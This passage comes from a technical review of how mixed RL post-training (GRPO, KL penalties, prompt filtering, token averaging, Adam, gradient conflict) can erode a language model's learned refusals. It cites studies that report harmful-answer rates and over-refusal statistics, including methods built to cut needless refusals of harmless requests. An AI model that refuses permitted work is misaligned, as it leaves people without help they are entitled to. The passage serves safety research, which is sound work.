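Recovery can also fail completely. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO without a KL penalty on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The model forgot puzzles it had solved and stopped sampling correct answers to them, so it had no signal from which to relearn them. Training stalled within 150 steps, and accuracy ended at 31.8%. Adding a small supervised term that trained the model on its own earlier correct answers raised accuracy to 58.6%.

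Missing signal only partly explains forgetting. Shen and colleagues also collected successful responses from RL runs on mathematics, code and logic puzzles and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Training on the responses in their original order caused more forgetting than training on them shuffled, and forgetting was similar when they kept the groups in which every response was correct. Keeping safety prompts informative may therefore not be enough to preserve what the model learned from them.

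A KL penalty can contribute to the update even when all the rewards in a group are identical. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested GRPO on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and found that the KL term dominated the update. An all-safe group can therefore help preserve refusals if the run has a KL penalty and the reference model refuses. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only partly reduced forgetting. It worked best on code, where the starting model could already solve, at least once in 64 attempts, nearly every problem it would ever solve. Refusals learned before RL are similar because the reference model already has them.

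*MCPO* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to prompts that the model has mastered, and measures drift from the model as it was one gradient step earlier. Because that reference moves with the model, the penalty can slow the drift but doesn't pull the model back. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, it raised average accuracy from 60.3% to 61.3%, much less than scheduled review did.

### Filtering out the uninformative prompts

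Groups without a reward gradient waste computation, so developers often remove them. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for mathematics RL from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling to do this. The trainer samples a group of responses for each prompt, discards any group whose responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. This step raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any component in the recipe.

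In the running example with $p=0.99$, the first 100 prompts yield about 89 informative mathematics groups and 0.8 informative safety groups. Refilling the batch brings these to about 99 and 0.9. Filtering leaves the ratio between them at 116 to 1, but it cuts safety prompts from 10% of the batch to less than 1%, while the sampling settings still show 10%. It also removes the all-safe groups through which a KL penalty could have preserved refusals, although *DAPO* omits that penalty.

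*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that the filter also removes the hardest prompts, because the responses in their groups are usually all wrong. On safety data, the filter therefore discards harmful requests that the model always complies with, as well as those it always refuses.

Ramesh and colleagues use a sampler that restores the intended task proportions after filtering, though their batches held only reasoning tasks. Doing the same here would require much more sampling, because the model would have to answer about 129 safety prompts to get 10 informative groups, and about 91 mathematics prompts to get 90. Sampling one response at a time doesn't avoid this problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* derives the expected number of responses needed before both outcomes appear as $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$, which is 3 at $p=0.5$ and 100 at $p=0.99$.

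Other developers filter prompts before training starts. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA removed every RL sample that the supervised model already passed 100% of the time and kept each domain's share of the batch fixed. Harder safety prompts would then replace the easy ones, and the safety signal would grow. If the shares were not fixed, removing eight of the ten safety prompts in the example would leave two alongside 90 mathematics prompts.

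Even when safety prompts keep a fixed share of the batch, those left after filtering may teach something different from the full set. If the model already refuses every plainly harmful request but often refuses harmless ones that look alarming, the filter keeps mostly the harmless ones, so the remaining prompts mostly reward answering. If the model then began to refuse fewer harmful requests, nothing in the batch would reveal it. NVIDIA measured pass rates again with the best RL checkpoint when progress levelled off, which would let prompts the model had forgotten how to handle return, but only after that point.

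Permanent removal is riskier. *ReNCE* (2026) drops a reasoning prompt for good once the model passes it more than 80% of the time. Under the same rule, a harmful request would leave the pool even if the model still complied once in eight attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a more cautious rule in its mathematics RL. After each epoch, it filters out problems with 100% accuracy but puts each one back with 1% probability, because the model may lose the ability to solve them.

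How much this matters depends on how quickly prompts become informative again. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that prompts moved between informative and uninformative during training, so filtering them once beforehand was unreliable. Over most of training, though, a prompt whose sampled responses were all correct in one epoch was all correct again in the next more than 80% of the time on single-turn tasks and 90% on multi-turn ones. Skipping such prompts for a while saves a lot of computation on tool calls. I expect developers to skip refusal prompts less often, since one unsafe response can matter more than one failed tool call.

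### When every response is unsafe

Chen and colleagues studied the opposite end, where safety training can't get started. They applied plain GRPO with a pass/fail safety reward to harmful prompts, using open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, a failure they call advantage collapse. If the chance of an unsafe response were the same for every prompt, it would have to be 92% to produce that many such groups. Yet the starting models gave harmful responses to only 35–57% of requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The models probably complied with some training prompts nearly every time and refused others just as consistently.

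They also observed what they call unsafe diversification. On difficult prompts, the model went on giving unsafe responses, and these became more varied in meaning. Chen and colleagues trace this to an entropy bonus, a term in their objective that rewards varied output. When all the rewards are equal, only the bonus and the KL penalty remain. If every response within reach is unsafe, the best policy becomes

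$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. Both were 1, so $\alpha=\tfrac12$, and two unsafe responses that started with odds of 9 to 1 end with odds of 3 to 1. Without the bonus, $\alpha=1$ and the flattening disappears. The derivation also excludes safe responses by assumption. If a rare one were within reach, the same flattening would raise its odds against a common unsafe one.

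Their remedy, Beacon, adds information from outside the group. For each harmful prompt, a supervised term trains the model on a safe reference answer, including its reasoning. The gradient of this term doesn't depend on the rewards, so it persists when all eight responses are unsafe. On benign prompts, an additional KL penalty keeps the model close to its behaviour before safety training. Harmful prompts don't get this additional penalty because it would hold the model to the behaviour that training is supposed to change. The ordinary KL penalty still applies to both harmful and benign prompts.

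Beacon also changes the RL part. It ranks responses by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, then drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in advantage. A reward model scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone. On benign prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal can't get the maximum reward.

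The table gives the average rate of harmful responses on three test sets, and over-refusal on harmless requests that look alarming, all in percent.

| Model | Harmful, start | Harmful, GRPO | Harmful, Beacon | Over-refusal, GRPO | Over-refusal, Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 33.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
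| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was also 2.3 to 4.6 points higher with Beacon than with GRPO. The paper's largest reported safety gain, 32.8 points, is Beacon's improvement over the starting model on an average of the harmful-response rates and over-refusal. Beacon beat GRPO by 8.4 to 23.3 points on the same measure.

Plain GRPO may have been a weak baseline. The KL weight of 1 is 25 times the weight in DeepSeekMath, and it strongly penalizes moving away from starting models that were often unsafe. Supervised training also accounts for much of the gain on the Qwen models. ThinkSafe, a supervised method whose dataset supplied Beacon's reference answers, had already brought those models' harmful-response rates below 6%. On the two DeepSeek models, however, ThinkSafe did worse than plain GRPO, and Beacon did better than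 both.

The ablations, all on Qwen3-8B, don't show that the reference answers are the essential component. Removing them raised the safety error from 1.88% to 4.68%, while keeping all the response pairs raised it to 5.42%. With pair filtering alone, 24% of responses to harmful prompts were safe. Adding the reference answers raised this to 50%, but a version with the other three components and no reference answers also reached 50%. Over-refusal rose from 1.2% to 7.8% without the separate reward for benign prompts, and to 6.6% without the benign-only KL penalty. The safety errors should be treated with some caution because the ablation table can't be using the combined measure throughout. One version has a safety error of 2.36% but over-refusal of 14.4%, which alone would add 3.6 points to the combined average.

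Restoring a nonzero advantage doesn't seem to be enough. Three existing methods for repairing collapsed advantages scored between 16.1% and 16.5% on the combined measure, slightly worse than plain GRPO at 15.5%. A graded safety score also restores an advantage by breaking the tie when every response in a group is unsafe, but the algorithm then reinforces the least unsafe response.

These experiments mixed harmful and benign prompts but included no mathematics or code with checked answers, so they don't measure interference from capability prompts. In a run that mixes safety and capability prompts and starts from a model that refuses reliably, most safety groups would contain only safe responses rather than only unsafe ones. The supervised term would still contribute to every update, much like the replay of past successes in the puzzle experiment, but its weight would have to be chosen relative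 to the mathematics gradient.

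## Do capability gradients outweigh or oppose safety gradients?

When a safety group does produce a reward gradient, the gradient's effect on the model depends on its size relative to the mathematics gradient and on the angle between the two. Researchers have measured both in RL, but only for capability tasks. The evidence on safety gradients comes mostly from supervised training, so one has to infer what happens in a mixed RL batch partly from how trainers combine gradients.

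### Some tasks produce much longer gradients

Wu and colleagues ran GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama-3.2-3B. One set of runs mixed four tasks: programming contest problems, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), questions about financial tables (FinQA), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Another set mixed three mathematics datasets, ranging from simple arithmetic to hard problems. No run included a safety task. Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt, so unequal sampling didn't cause the differences in gradient size.

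Sampling noise makes a batch's gradient longer than the true gradient, and the excess is large in a model with billions of weights. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, because independent noise in the halves averages out. To save computation, they did this only for the last attention block. They also checked the first and middle blocks of the 3B Qwen model and found the same pattern, with the longest gradients from code and FinQA and the shortest from MATH.

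On the 7B model, the squared gradient norm for code reached 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematics mix, the squared norm for simple arithmetic reached 33 times that of the others. The gradients themselves were therefore up to 3.9 and 5.7 times as long, so arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

The tasks with long gradients didn't have the most to gain, which makes that harder to justify. Wu and colleagues measured the gain at each step as the average training reward just after it minus the average just before. Code had some of the smallest gains despite having the longest gradients, and arithmetic gained least in the second half of training. In theory, the squared gradient length within one task should be roughly proportional to the remaining room for improvement. But the constant of proportionality depends on the curvature of the task's objective,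 so it can differ between tasks.

They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were longer, while giving each task at least a 10% chance. In the four-task mix, this lowered average accuracy for all three models at every setting they tried. At the main setting, the 7B model fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. In the mathematics mix, two models got worse and the 3B Qwen model improved slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%. This is good evidence against giving extra weight to tasks with long gradients, but it doesn't establish that they should have less, because the experiment only increased an advantage they already had.

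The cause of the imbalance is unknown. Within a task, larger advantages went with longer gradients, but at the same average advantage FinQA's gradients were much longer than MATH's. The level of reward didn't explain the differences either. Nor did prompt length, since arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the longest gradients in its mix. Wu and colleagues expected response length not to matter because their loss averages over tokens, and they found no connection. (The expectation itself is doubtful, because an average of many token gradients pointing in different directions tends to be shorter than an average of a few.)

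Equalizing the advantages of safety and capability prompts, as group normalization roughly does, doesn't equalize their gradients. The safety gradient may not be the smaller one, since mathematics had the smallest gradients in the four-task mix.

### Averaging over tokens favours long responses

Response length matters much more when the trainer pools tokens from different kinds of prompt. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so every response has equal weight. The alternative, as *Part I* defines it, sums the loss over all tokens in all samples and divides by the total number of tokens.

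Suppose a batch contains 90 mathematics rollouts of 8,000 tokens each and 10 refusals of 200 tokens each. With averaging over all tokens, the refusals' share of the weight is

$$\frac{10\times200}{10\times200+90\times8000}=\frac{2000}{722000}\approx0.28\%.$$

With averaging per response it is 10%, or 36 times as much.

*DAPO* introduced the token-level loss to fix a problem in mathematics training. Per-response averaging gives each token of a very long response little weight, so training did too little to discourage gibberish and repetition, and responses kept growing. The token-level loss gives long responses more influence and shorter ones less. In *DAPO*, only shorter mathematics responses lost influence, but in a mixed batch the refusals would lose some too.

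Whether that happens depends on how the trainer averages over tokens. *HISPO* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, writes the DAPO objective for one prompt's group at a time, dividing by the number of tokens in that group. This way, long mathematics responses can't take weight from a safety group, and safety keeps its 10%. A trainer that pools tokens over the whole batch gives it 0.28%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, sensibly advises developers to check which kind of averaging their trainer uses. However, it says token averaging spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer thinly, when per-response averaging is what does this.

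The 0.28% is a share of the weight, so it may exaggerate the imbalance in gradients. If the gradients of individual tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the summed gradient of an 8,000-token solution would be about $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ times as large as that of a 200-token refusal, not 40 times.

Token averaging also changes what the model learns within a safety group. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that when good and bad responses differ in length, token averaging shifts the balance between reinforcing the good ones and discouraging the bad ones. Suppose six of eight responses to a harmful request are 200-token refusals, and the other two are compliant answers of 1,000 tokens. With per-response averaging, the refusals' advantages add up to +3.46 and the compliant answers' to −3.46. With token averaging, the compliant answers get five times as much weight as the refusals. The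 update then mostly makes those two harmful answers less likely and does less to reinforce refusal.

Agent tasks have a similar problem with steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, turns each step of a task into a training sample, then normalizes the result so that tasks with more steps don't get proportionally more weight. It taught refusals in the supervised stage and used only capability tasks in the RL stage that followed. If refusals had shared the RL batch, the normalization would have mattered more, because a refusal can end a task at the first step.

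### Gradient clipping and Adam

Many trainers also scale down the total gradient if it is longer than a set maximum. Wu and colleagues used a maximum of 1 in their runs. This limit is separate from GRPO's clipping of probability ratios.

Suppose the mathematics part of the gradient has length 10, the safety part has length 1, and they are at right angles. The total length is $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\approx10.05$, so the trainer divides the gradient by 10.05, which shrinks the safety part to about 0.1. In a batch of safety prompts alone, the safety part would have kept its length of 1, so the mathematics gradient has cut the safety step to about a tenth without opposing it. The ratio between the two parts is still 10 to 1, so if every batch looked like this, a higher learning rate would make up for the loss.

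The optimizer can have a similar effect. Adam, a widely used one, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its gradient and its squared gradient. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the rule, which apart from a correction for the first few steps is

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

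Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss for one weight at step $t$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly the averages discount past steps, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose safety prompts produce a steady gradient of 1 on some weight, while mathematics prompts alternate between +10 and −10. The mathematics gradients cancel over time, so $m$ averages about 1. But the squared gradient averages 101, so $\sqrt{v}$ is about 10, and the mathematics prompts slow safety learning on this weight to about a tenth of its speed with safety prompts alone.

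Adam also largely cancels clipping that stays constant across steps. If every gradient is divided by 10.05, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink equally, so the step hardly changes. Irregular clipping still matters, because a spike in the mathematics gradient shrinks the safety signal in the same batch. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so the slowdown is confined to weights that both kinds of prompt affect, and safety prompts can move a weight at nearly full speed if mathematics prompts barely affect it.

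*AdaTask* (2022) addresses this problem in multi-task learning generally by keeping separate running averages for each task, so that one task's large gradients don't reduce the step size for another. In the example above, the safety part would then move at full speed. This takes more memory, because with two kinds of prompt Adam has to store four running averages for every weight instead of two.

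### The argument that RL updates barely overlap

So far the two gradients have not opposed each other. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* argues that in RL they usually don't. Write $S_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $k$ more likely, and $\bar S$ for the average of these directions over the group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so $\bar S$ drops out of the prompt's gradient:

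$$g=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_kS_k=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_k\,(S_k-\bar S).$$

This cancellation leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If $V_i^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of those differences for task $i$, the expected inner product between the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$ can't exceed $V_iV_j$ in absolute value. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so its bound depends on the full length of $S$. The measured lengths were about 7.1 for $S$ in supervised training, 0.1 for $S$ in RL, and 0.01 for the differences.

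The paper trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, science, logic and code, with no safety task and no KL penalty. It compared the total change in the weights from separate runs on different tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was around $10^{-5}$ for RL and ranged from $10^{-1}$ to nearly 1 for supervised training. For the directions $S$, it was about $10^{-3}$ for RL and $10^{-1}$ for supervised training. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about $2.6\times10^{-5}$, so the RL updates looked essentially unrelated.

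These measurements are stronger evidence than the theory. The theoretical bound limits the size of the inner product but not the angle between the gradients. Two gradients of length 0.01 in exactly opposite directions have an inner product of only −0.0001, but they cancel completely. The paper adds an argument about angles, but it assumes that the differences for one task are only weakly related to those for another. With 16 rollouts per group, the strength of that relation must be below about 0.06 for the argument to be informative, and the paper acknowledges that it won't always be small. Sampling the two tasks independently doesn't guarantee a weak relation, because their average gradients can still point in opposite directions.

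The zero-sum property also matters less than it appears to, because $S$ averages to zero when the model samples its own responses, as the calculation for baselines showed. Removing $\bar S$ therefore mostly removes noise. This fits the small difference the paper found between GRPO and PPO, which normalizes over the whole batch. Adding together separately trained updates kept 94.2% of single-task performance with GRPO and 92.9% with PPO.

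The bound is probably looser for safety prompts. Two attempts at a mathematics problem may share most of their wording, while a refusal and a compliant answer have little in common. A safety group that contains both should therefore have a larger $V$.

The table shows how many percentage points each training method added to the starting model's average accuracy on six benchmarks. "Staged" means training on one task after another.

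| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| RL, a separate model for each task | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| RL, mixed | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| RL, staged | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| Supervised, mixed | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Supervised, staged | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| Parallel-RL, updates added together | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| Parallel-RL, with brief joint training | +10.7 | +8.0 |

Staged training worked very badly for supervised learning but was the better choice for RL. Mixed RL, the setting that matters most here, did slightly worse than training a separate model for each task. The paper suggests that gradient imbalance may be one reason.

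Parallel-RL, the method the paper builds on these findings, trains a separate copy of the model on each task and adds the weight changes together. The paper reports that simple addition retained about 95% of single-task performance, but this measure is generous because the untrained 7B model would score 90% on it. Measured by improvement over the starting model, addition kept 71% of the gain for the smaller model and about half for the larger one. Further training on 5% of the data more than made up the loss. In an ablation, leaving out one task's update lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised it slightly on the others, which suggests that the updates were largely separate.

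Some tasks interfered with each other even there. Merging a model trained on logic games such as Sudoku with the mathematics model lowered performance by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games. Merging the games model with the code model also lowered performance on both tasks. In the paper's two-dimensional plot, the directions $S$ for the games overlapped with those for mathematics and code, while the tasks in the main experiment formed separate clusters.

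*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also merged models trained on separate capability tasks, and again found that RL updates conflict less than supervised ones. On mathematics, the total change in an 8B Llama model's weights had length 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after RL. Supervised training on the model's own successful responses gave 2.36, so much of the difference comes from training on the model's own text. When the models were merged with TIES, a standard method, performance fell by an average of 7.1% for RL and 19% for supervised training. Even with RL, accuracy on logic puzzles fell by 24% to 56%, depending on how the models were merged.

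To check that the direction of the changes mattered, Ren and colleagues moved each model's weights towards those of a model for another task and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. Random changes did little harm to either the supervised or the RL models. Moving towards another task hurt the supervised models noticeably but not the RL models.

Part of their explanation is that RL updates shrink as the model masters a task, because the rewards stop varying. In a mixed batch, this could work against safety if the model masters refusal well before mathematics.

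### When one domain damages another

Training on one domain after another can also do serious damage in RL. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each domain and no safety task. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on a science test, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. Before any of this training, the model scored only about 10%, so some of the gain and loss may reflect how often it answered in the required format.

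Training order mattered a great deal. Training on mathematics and then science gave 40.8% on science, better than training on science alone, and did not hurt performance on mathematics. Training on science lowered accuracy on logic by 7.6 points when it came before logic training and by 5.1 points when it came after.

This may help explain why staged training did so well in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. That paper used only one order, which began with mathematics and then science, as Yang and colleagues found favourable. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, science and logic, mixed training had the best average, 71.9%, compared with 56.3% to 70.0% for the six possible orders. Accuracy on mathematics was still lower with mixed training, at 80.4%, than for a model trained on mathematics alone, at 82.8%. Presumably the mixture did well because each domain's prompts kept correcting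 the damage from the others. Safety prompts in a mixed batch could do the same if they supply enough signal.

Opposition also appears in measurements taken during training. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a model during mixed RL on several visual capabilities and calculated, for each capability, the direction that would bring the model closer to a specialist in it. The cosines between several pairs of these directions were repeatedly negative at different stages of training. The directions are not reward gradients, but the negative cosines suggest that the capabilities needed different changes to the same weights.

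*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens were largely perpendicular, while gradients for the same ability pointed in similar directions. It also measured interference between the two abilities, mostly on questions where the model was already good at both, and it treats the perpendicular gradients as a sign of competition. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* treats perpendicular updates as a sign that tasks can coexist, so the angle alone evidently doesn't show whether two tasks will interfere.

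### Safety conflicts in a few attention heads

The direct evidence on safety comes from supervised training. Attention heads are small units within a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in each head separately. Their conflict score is

$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}\,\exp\big(H_{\text{gen}}(h)-H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big).$$

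The first factor is near 1 when the safety and capability gradients for head $h$ point in opposite directions. $H_{\text{gen}}$ ranks heads by how much switching them off changes accuracy on general questions, and $H_{\text{safe}}$ ranks them by how much it changes the refusal rate. A head scores high if its gradients conflict and it matters more for general abilities than for refusal.

Their method, CAST, trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. They compared this with other choices on a dataset of 10,000 harmful and benign requests, changing only each head's query projection. Each cell gives average capability, then average safety, in percent.

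| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The choice of heads clearly mattered for Qwen and Mistral. For Llama, training the highest-conflict heads was only slightly worse than training a random quarter, and most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. After safety training on all heads, Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.4% to 20.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model stopped writing out its working, as the sample outputs give only an answer.

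Cai and colleagues also report that neither factor of the score predicted the damage well by itself. They could not predict the damage well from gradient conflict in a head without also knowing how much the model relied on that head.

CAST and the related *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) both measure how much capability a model loses to safety training. The latter also tries to keep safety updates away from directions that support general abilities. A mixed RL batch raises the opposite worry, that capability training will weaken safety. The angle between the two gradients is the same in either case, but the rest of CAST's score would have to be reversed. CAST gives low scores to heads on which refusal depends, because safety training can change them with little loss of capability, but those may be the heads that mathematics training should leave alone.

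### How nearly perpendicular updates can still interfere

These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. The figure of $10^{-5}$ compares total changes from separate runs, each the sum of many steps. Two tasks could help each other early on and oppose each other later, and their totals could still be almost perpendicular. In a mixed run, each of those conflicts affects training when it occurs.

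A slight opposition can also be enough when one gradient is much longer than the other. In the batch of 90 mathematics prompts and 10 safety prompts, safety gets worse when $g_M\cdot g_S$ falls below $-\lVert g_S\rVert^2/9$. In terms of the angle, the condition is

$$\cos(g_M,g_S)<-\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{9\,\lVert g_M\rVert}.$$

If the safety and mathematics gradients are equally long, safety declines when the cosine between them is below −0.11. If the mathematics gradient is five times as long, the threshold is −0.022. A cosine of −0.03 would then be enough to make safety decline, though it would look negligible in a report on gradient angles.

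Noise can hide a conflict of that size. If each measured gradient is a true signal plus independent noise ten times as long, the measured cosine is about a hundredth of the true one, so a real cosine of −0.5 appears as −0.005. The split-batch method that Wu and colleagues used for gradient lengths would also help measure angles.

A cosine computed over all the weights can also hide a conflict. If the two gradients are exactly opposed in a few attention heads that account for 1% of each gradient's squared length, and perpendicular everywhere else, the overall cosine is only −0.01, even though refusal may depend heavily on those heads.

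Perpendicular updates can still affect the same behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on the sum of two weights. Safety training raises the first weight, and mathematics training later lowers the second by the same amount. The updates are perpendicular, but the second cancels the first's effect on refusal. To predict this loss of refusal, one would compare the mathematics update with the direction that most increases refusal, rather than with the change safety training made. This comparison also works when the safety groups provide no gradient.

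Finally, an update that starts out perpendicular to the directions that affect safety may not stay that way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies fine-tuning on harmless tasks and argues that the curvature of the task's loss gradually turns the updates towards those directions. It derives a law in which the decline in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Roughly, if the drift in those directions starts from zero and accelerates steadily, it grows with the square of time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Doubling the length of training would then multiply the damage by 16, and checking gradient angles at the start would not reveal the problem.

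*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether gradient conflict is necessary for harmless fine-tuning examples to damage safety. It fine-tuned models on the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three damaged safety to a similar degree. The training included no safety prompts to correct the drift, so the damage in a mixed RL batch could be much smaller, but choosing capability prompts with little gradient conflict would not be enough to prevent it.

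## What happens to the refusal of harmful requests in capability-only and mixed training?

The simplest way to test whether capability training weakens refusal is to train only on mathematics or code and count harmful answers before and after. Because such a run has no safety prompts to reinforce refusal, it shows the effect of the capability prompts alone. Runs that mix in safety prompts then show how many are needed to keep refusal from weakening, and how much over-refusal they cause.

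### Reinforcement learning without safety prompts

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for RLVR. They tested six Qwen2.5 models after RL on mathematics or code, five with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Other groups had trained three of the models, and Cho and colleagues trained the other three. The paper's text gives the training data for their own runs as GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but its table of settings lists the harder MATH set. None of the runs included safety prompts. They compared these models with two 32B models, OpenThinker and s1.1, which other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

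Each model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets. A broad collection called BeaverTails supplied 1,000 of them, and the smaller sets covered hate speech (178), physical safety (100), general harmful questions (100) and controversial topics (40). One classifier scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and a second labeled it as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model. Across the six RL models, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points, and the average score hardly changed. Across the two supervised models, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 points. The paper concludes that RLVR can improve reasoning while keeping safety guardrails in place.

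The RL models differ from one another in ways their average does not show. The following percentages of harmful answers are averages of the published rates for each test set, weighted by its number of requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
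| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The rate of harmful answers fell only in the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math, which initially gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests and so had little refusal to lose. In the other four models it rose, by up to 4 points. Some of those rises could be chance, but the 32B model's probably isn't, because its rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about 1 point. That model was also the safest at the start, which makes it the closest match to the models developers usually worry about.

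RL still damaged refusal far less than supervised training did, but it also improved these models' mathematics far less. On the AIME 2024 competition, RL raised the 32B model's score from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two supervised models reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The 7B instruction-tuned model's scores fell by a point during mathematics RL on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder problems. A run that changes a model's mathematics this little could be expected to change its refusals little too. The smaller loss of refusal fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that RL moves the weights much less than supervised training does, but it doesn't show what RL would do to refusal if it raised ability as much as supervised training did.

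### A safety bound that treats each prompt separately

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect safety to survive. They suppose that the model answers a prompt $x$ by first choosing one of a finite number of paths $r$, roughly a line of response. A path succeeds at the task with probability $g_x(r)$ and is safe with probability $s_x(r)$. Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each path by $w_x(r)=\exp(g_x(r)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so successful paths become more likely. The expected safety of the answer changes by

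$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s_x]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s_x]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_x,w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w_x]},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. (The paper states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its proof gives an equality.) If success and safety are unrelated across the paths, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety where it was.

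For a mathematics problem this is true but uninteresting, because nearly every path is safe anyway. The important case is a harmful request, which doesn't appear in the training data. Cho and colleagues suggest a reward of zero outside the trained task. Every path then has $g_x(r)=0$ and a weight of 1, so the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change in how the model answers harmful requests.

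That prediction depends on a step in the proof where the objective "separates over each $x$", so the best response to each prompt can be found independently of the others. This would hold for a model that stored separate probabilities for each prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. The proof therefore leaves out any effect that training on mathematics has on refusal.

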